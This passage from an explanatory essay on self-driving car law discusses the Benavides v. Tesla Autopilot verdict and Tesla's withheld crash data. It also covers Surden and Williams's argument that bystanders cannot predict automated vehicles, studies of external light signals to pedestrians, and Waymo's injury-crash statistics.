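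The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have confined Autopilot to suitable roads and done more to keep drivers attentive. One of their experts said a longer lockout would have prevented the crash. Their claims were for defective design and failure to warn, but the facts resemble Smith's negligent enabling, since the car had detected repeated misuse and kept re-enabling Autopilot. Tesla's 2023 update added suspensions for drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings.

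In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the victims' losses at about $129 million, which made Tesla's share roughly $42.6 million. It then added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

The outcome depended on who was hurt. Under comparative fault, courts reduce injured people's damages by their share of the blame, and in most states someone who was mostly to blame gets nothing. A driver in McGee's position would usually have collected nothing from Tesla on these percentages, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Benavides and Angulo were bystanders, so McGee's fault reduced Tesla's share of the damages but did not bar their claims.

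Tesla (2025) argued in its post-trial motion that McGee alone caused the injuries. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce makes the industry's argument in its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). Florida law judges a product by the state of the art when the company made it. The Chamber argues that few cars in 2019 restricted driver assistance to certain roads, watched the driver with a camera, or braked automatically for hazards outside the lane. It also argues that if Tesla has to pay because it offered one safety feature without these others, manufacturers will stop offering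 that feature.

The objection is fair for the braking claim, because a car that brakes for things outside its lane may also brake when there is no hazard. It is less convincing for the other two features, because General Motors had been selling Super Cruise, which watched the driver with a camera and worked only on mapped highways, since 2017. Tesla also kept changing its cars' software after it sold them, so Smith would question whether the date of manufacture is the right one to use, though the wording of Florida's statute favours Tesla on that point.

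The punitive damages may be easier to challenge. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the appeals court to reverse the judgment or at least limit this part of the award to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the limit were based on Tesla's share of the compensation, it would be about $128 million.

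The case partly supports Hubbard, because a jury was able to apply ordinary product law to a complicated system. But the verdict took more than six years. Smith and Neznamov point out that the expense of suing deters some people, and that others settle for only part of what they lost.

### Who holds the data

Surden and Williams expected that the data automated vehicles record would make fault clearer after a crash. In the Benavides case, such data existed, but the plaintiffs could not get it from Tesla for years.

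Thadani and Siddiqui reported in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that, moments after the crash, the car uploaded a "collision snapshot" to Tesla's servers and marked its own copy for deletion. Tesla told the plaintiffs it did not have the data. In 2024 their lawyers recovered the Autopilot computer from the Florida Highway Patrol and brought in a hacker. Within minutes, he found the data in a copy of the computer's contents, along with confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. Tesla then said the data had been on its servers all along.

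Tesla's lawyer called the company "clumsy" but denied that it had hidden anything. Judge Bloom found insufficient evidence that the failure was intentional, but she ordered Tesla to reimburse the plaintiffs for the cost of retrieving the data.

The recovered data showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, a distance the car would cover in 1.3 seconds at 62 mph. Tesla's lawyer told the jury that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lawyer said that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. Both lawyers relied on the same video, which established what the car had detected, but the jury still had to decide who should have prevented the crash.

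American courts let each side demand information from the other before trial through a process called discovery, but this works only if the company searches its own systems competently and honestly. A 2015 federal law gives a car's owner or lessee ownership of the data in its event data recorder, which stores readings such as speed and braking from around the time of a crash. The law does not help a bystander, and it does not cover video or files on the maker's servers. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla had since tightened access, and that he could not extract the same data if the crash happened today.

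This is also a problem for Smith's theory. A company's knowledge can add to its duties only if an injured person can prove the company had it, and the company holds most of the evidence. Requiring makers to preserve crash data and give investigators a copy would address this more directly than a large verdict years later.

### When there is no driver

A driverless car has nobody like McGee or Vasquez behind the wheel, so the blame that a jury would have put on the driver has to go to the company, another road user or nobody. A robotaxi company also has a great deal of proximity, in Smith's sense, because it owns the car, monitors every trip and can change the software overnight. It may never have sold the car, so an injured person would have less need to rely on post-sale duties and could sue the company for negligence as the car's operator.

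All this should make robotaxi companies easier to sue than Tesla was, and gives them good reason to settle strong claims before a court rules on them. Cruise reportedly paid between $8 million and $12 million to the woman its car dragged in San Francisco. The settlement compensated her but produced no court decision that the next injured person could cite.

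## Can people nearby predict what a self-driving car will do?

A robotaxi company whose car hits a pedestrian can argue that she was at fault because she should have seen what the car was about to do. That argument assumes she could have predicted the car's movements. Surden and Williams questioned this assumption in *Autonomous Vehicles, Predictability, and Law*, presented at We Robot on 1 April 2016. They published the full argument in the Cardozo Law Review the same year, under the title *Technological Opacity, Predictability, and Self-Driving Cars*.

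### Reading the driver

Before self-driving cars, people controlled the machines that could go almost anywhere, such as ordinary cars, while computers controlled machines that could hardly go anywhere, such as lifts. Surden and Williams argue that people could broadly predict what both kinds would do. A self-driving car is new because it combines a car's freedom of movement with computer control.

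People predict what a human driver will do partly through theory of mind, the ability to infer what others perceive, intend and will do next. They extrapolate from their own minds, usually without noticing. A pedestrian who sees a driver looking down at a phone will wait, because she knows how little of the road she would notice while reading a message. Surden and Williams think this ability probably prevents a great deal of physical harm. A computer has no face to read, so people may have some accidents that they now avoid.

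Theory of mind can also mislead people who apply it to a machine. In Surden and Williams's example, a self-driving car slows down as it approaches a crosswalk. A human driver who did this would usually be letting the pedestrian cross, so the pedestrian assumes the car will stop. But the car may only be following a rule to slow down near crosswalks, and may not stop.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the car has slowed to 15 mph and is 40 feet away when she steps off the kerb. It will reach her in less than two seconds, and she needs about three to cross the lane, so she is safe only if it brakes. If it detects her at once, it can probably stop in time, because at that speed it needs roughly 25 feet to react and stop on a dry road. So her mistake leads to an injury only if something else also goes wrong, such as the computer detecting her late or her stepping out when the car is much closer.

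### Opacity when nothing is broken

Surden and Williams call the underlying problem technological opacity. In an October 2015 talk, reported in Stanford Law School's *Baby, You Can Drive My Car*, Surden defined it as being unable to tell what state a technological system is in or why it acts as it does. Surden and Williams focus on ordinary people's difficulty in understanding or predicting a system that works as designed, so there is no fault to repair, as there would be if a car's brakes failed.

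Opacity is also different from being a "black box", which usually means a system with hidden inner workings. Most people don't know how a lift's controller chooses the next floor, but the lift rarely surprises them because they know what it can do. A car's engineers may understand its software well, while a pedestrian at the kerb doesn't and only needs to know whether the car will stop.

People near a self-driving car cannot see what it has detected. A pedestrian can often tell which way a driver is facing, but she can't tell whether a sensor has picked her out from the background. Elaine Herzberg could not have known that Uber's software had not classified her as a pedestrian. The car's priorities are hidden too. If its engineers put caution ahead of speed, it may refuse a gap that a human driver would take, and the driver behind, who expected it to go, has to brake. Machine learning makes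 both problems worse because engineers train the software on examples instead of writing out every rule, so there may be no simple rule for a bystander to learn.

In the conference abstract, Surden and Williams said that most experts expected self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers, and that the cars' behaviour was "quite predictable overall" to the engineers who designed them. The word "overall" is important because engineers may know how often a car gives way at crosswalks without knowing whether it will give way to a particular person in particular lighting. This is close to Karnow's worry about what makers can foresee.

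### Whose fault is a misunderstanding?

Predictability matters legally because comparative fault reduces a pedestrian's damages if she was partly to blame. To decide whether she was, a jury asks what a reasonable person would have done in her place. A reasonable person watches the traffic and anticipates where it will go. Many state codes, for example, forbid pedestrians to step suddenly in front of a vehicle that is too close to stop. A pedestrian can obey that rule only if she can judge what the vehicle will do.

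If her injuries cost $100,000 and the jury considers her 40% responsible for stepping out, she receives $60,000. If the jurors accept that a reasonable person would also have expected the car to stop, they should assign her little or no blame. In the few states that deny damages to anybody who was even slightly at fault, she gets nothing unless the jury assigns her no blame at all.

She would still have to show the company was at fault. The car worked as designed, so she could not claim a manufacturing defect. She would probably argue that the design was defective because an external signal, or a clearer way of slowing down, would have prevented the accident at a reasonable cost. Her case may weaken as robotaxis become familiar. A jury in Phoenix, where Waymo has carried passengers for years, might expect a reasonable pedestrian to know how its cars behave.

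### What to signal, and who should require it

Surden and Williams want self-driving cars to show people nearby what the cars have detected, what they are about to do and what they are capable of. One light could show a pedestrian that the car has detected her, and another could show that it will stop. The car's capabilities get less attention but may matter just as much, since people might assume that a computer-driven car can see through fog or stop in any distance.

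They describe four roles for government. It could coordinate manufacturers, so that a green light does not mean "you may cross" on one company's cars and "this car is going" on another's. It could standardise how the cars behave, for instance how they slow down when giving way. It could set a performance standard, which would require that ordinary people can predict a car's movements but let the maker decide how to achieve this. Or it could rely on injury lawsuits, since a maker that has to pay for accidents caused by confusion has a reason to prevent them.

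The American noise rule for electric cars, which Levy and Hwang used as an example in 2015, is already something like a performance standard. It sets minimum sound levels for low speeds but lets each manufacturer choose its own sound. A similar rule for self-driving cars might require that 95 out of 100 ordinary pedestrians be able to tell within two seconds whether the car will stop.

Surden and Williams are more cautious about detailed rules because the technology is changing quickly. A rule that fixed the colour and position of a lamp could commit every manufacturer to a design before anybody knew whether it worked. Injury suits avoid that problem, but they come only after somebody has been hurt, and other manufacturers may learn nothing from a settlement about what went wrong.

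Surden and Williams expected a federal mandate by 2020 for radio equipment that broadcasts a car's position, speed and direction to other vehicles several times a second. NHTSA proposed one in January 2017 but never adopted it. In 2020 the Federal Communications Commission, which allocates radio frequencies, gave more than half of the band reserved for vehicle communication to Wi-Fi and similar uses. NHTSA withdrew its proposal in 2023.

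The mandate would have centered on a type of radio that much of the industry was abandoning for a cellular one, which was a reason to be cautious about it. But a car's radio is of little use until other cars have one too, so manufacturers had little reason to install it without a mandate. The radios would mainly have helped vehicles predict each other's movements. Pedestrians would have benefited only indirectly, unless they carried a compatible device.

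### The Google car and the bus

On 14 February 2016, nearly seven weeks before the talk, a Google test car made a bad prediction of its own and hit a city bus in Mountain View, California. The car was in the right-hand lane of a wide road when it came to sandbags around a storm drain. It waited for some traffic to pass, then moved left at under 2 mph and hit the side of the bus, which was travelling at about 15 mph. Nobody was hurt.

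Google said the car had detected the bus and predicted that it would yield. The test driver had seen the bus in the mirror and expected the same. Google accepted some responsibility and adjusted the software to treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield.

The collision supports Surden and Williams only in part. Their argument is about people who cannot predict a computer, but here the computer failed to predict the bus driver. The test driver, who could rely on theory of mind, also failed to predict him. The bus driver may also have assumed that the car would stay where it was. An external signal might have helped with that, but it would not have corrected the car's own prediction.

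### Do pedestrians need to see a driver?

For *Ghost Driver* (Rothenbücher and colleagues, 2016), researchers at Stanford, including Wendy Ju, tested how people react to an empty driver's seat. They hid the driver in a costume that looked like a car seat and had him drive through a crosswalk and a traffic circle. Sixty-seven people took part. Pedestrians reported seeing no driver, but most managed the encounter smoothly, except when the car moved into the crosswalk just as they were about to cross.

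This result suggests that pedestrians are not helpless without a face to look at, but it doesn't undermine the crosswalk example, because the trouble came when the car did something unexpected. Since the hidden driver was a human imitating a computer, the study could not test the stranger mistakes that real software might make.

Pedestrians may read drivers' faces less often than they think. *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers* (AlAdawy and colleagues, 2019) found that, in representative light, over 90% of people could not tell where a driver 15 metres away was looking, and could not see the driver at all at 30 metres. In most encounters with a possible conflict, pedestrians had started to cross before they could see the driver, so they must have been relying mostly on how the car moved.

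This weakens the part of the argument that depends on faces and gestures. Surden and Williams can reply that people also use theory of mind to interpret movement, as in their crosswalk example. *eHMI for All* (Colley, Kopp and colleagues, 2026) supports both points. They write that road users generally infer a vehicle's intentions from its motion, and succeed when the situation is clear. A car that is starting to slow down is harder to interpret, because it may be giving way, approaching cautiously or responding to uncertainty about what is ahead.

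### Do external signals help?

Colley and colleagues tested a band of cyan light around the car that pulses when the car is giving way. Forty people aged 21 to 30 wore virtual-reality headsets and took turns as pedestrians, cyclists and drivers. Nobody told them what the light meant. They rated their feeling of safety at 0.64 without the light and 1.62 with it, on a scale from −3 to +3. Trust rose from 2.97 to 3.72 out of 5.

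Their behaviour changed less. The light made no significant difference to how soon pedestrians stepped into the road. Drivers entered the junction about 1.3 seconds sooner with it, but cyclists entered about 1.4 seconds later. The automated vehicle they encountered always gave way, so the experiment could not show whether the light would lead people to trust a car that was not going to stop.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, made the task harder by adding a second lane of automated vehicles. (An "eHMI" is an external signal.) Their 45 participants, also in virtual reality, had to cross both lanes, but cars in only one lane gave way. Some cars displayed an instruction to the pedestrian ("Walk" or "Stop"), while others displayed what the vehicle was doing ("Braking" or "Driving").

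| Which cars had signals | Average wait before crossing |
|---|---|
| None | 11.7 seconds |
| Near lane only, describing the vehicle | 8.9 seconds |
| Near lane only, instructing the pedestrian | 7.6 seconds |
| Far lane only | 9.1 to 9.5 seconds |
| Both lanes | 13.4 to 15.0 seconds |

Ye and colleagues interpret the longer waits with signals in both lanes as a sign of mental effort. That is plausible, but waiting is also sensible when one car displays "Walk" and another displays "Stop". Shorter waits are not always safer.

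More worryingly, some pedestrians responded to a signal from a car giving way in the far lane and paid too little attention to the near lane, where cars were not giving way. Participants preferred instructions to descriptions, but instructions caused more of these mistakes. Ye and colleagues counted people as misled if they looked and waited for less time than a threshold, so a car would not necessarily have hit them. Still, it is risky for a vehicle to display "Walk" when it cannot control the others. *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (2025) also found that signals helped some pedestrians but might distract them.

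Both virtual-reality studies tested small groups of young adults, and neither can show how people would respond after seeing the same signal every day for a year. There is a reasonable case for a light that shows what the car is doing, particularly when the car is slowing down, but the case for requiring every manufacturer to fit one is not yet strong.

### What cars signal now

Federal vehicle standards do not require external signals for automated driving, so companies have developed their own. Waymo uses a roof display to show pedestrians that the car is giving way and to warn drivers behind it about people crossing. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, uses lights and sounds. Surden and Williams hoped coordination would prevent separate designs, but trying several might help companies find out which works.

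Regulators have paid more attention to a simpler signal, a lamp that shows when the computer is driving. SAE recommends turquoise, a colour that other vehicle lamps do not use. In December 2023 Mercedes-Benz announced that California and Nevada had allowed it to use turquoise lamps with its level 3 system. The lamps could help a police officer who sees somebody behind the wheel looking at a screen. They are less useful to a pedestrian, because they do not show whether the car has detected her or is about to stop.

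Pedestrians might behave differently if they could predict what a self-driving car would do. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, Adam Millard-Ball used game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others do, to argue that pedestrians could step out freely in front of cars they knew would always stop. Such cars would be very predictable but also very slow in a crowded city. A manufacturer could avoid this by making its cars more assertive, but pedestrians would then be less sure that a car would stop.

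### What crash rates can and cannot show

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, enough for a useful comparison with human drivers. Waymo counts seven crashes that injured pedestrians over that distance, compared with an estimated 93 for average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. It counts nine crashes that injured cyclists, compared with an estimated 65 for human drivers. These are reductions of 93% and 86%, and Waymo's counts include crashes that were not its fault.

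The company produced these figures itself, and it raised the human estimate to allow for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the estimate for pedestrians would still be above 60. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, estimated that Waymo's overall rate of crashes that people would typically report to the police was 68% below that of human drivers. IIHS president David Harkey called the cars safer "on a limited scale", and the institute wants better federal monitoring.

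These totals make it very unlikely that opacity has cancelled out the safety benefits of Waymo's cars, but we can't tell from them how much harm opacity causes. A car that senses in every direction and brakes quickly can avoid hitting a pedestrian who has misread it, and the crash figures then leave out the misreading. If four of the seven pedestrian crashes happened because somebody expected the car to stop, a clearer signal might have prevented four injuries, even though Waymo's record would still be 93% better than the human estimate.

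Other crashes have nothing to do with predictability. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had no time to interpret the car's behavior, so a signal light on the roof would not have helped.

Rear-end crashes should be more revealing, because the driver behind has to predict when the car in front will brake. *Rise of the machines*, the study behind the IIHS announcement, found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. Some of that gap is expected, because Waymo's software controls only its own car and the driver behind is usually human. But if Waymo's braking seriously confused the drivers behind, they should hit its cars more often than human-driven ones, and they hit them less often.

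To measure opacity directly, researchers would need to count how often a pedestrian starts to cross and then jumps back, or the car has to brake hard because she misread it. Waymo's cameras record such moments, but federal crash reports include them only if they end in a crash.
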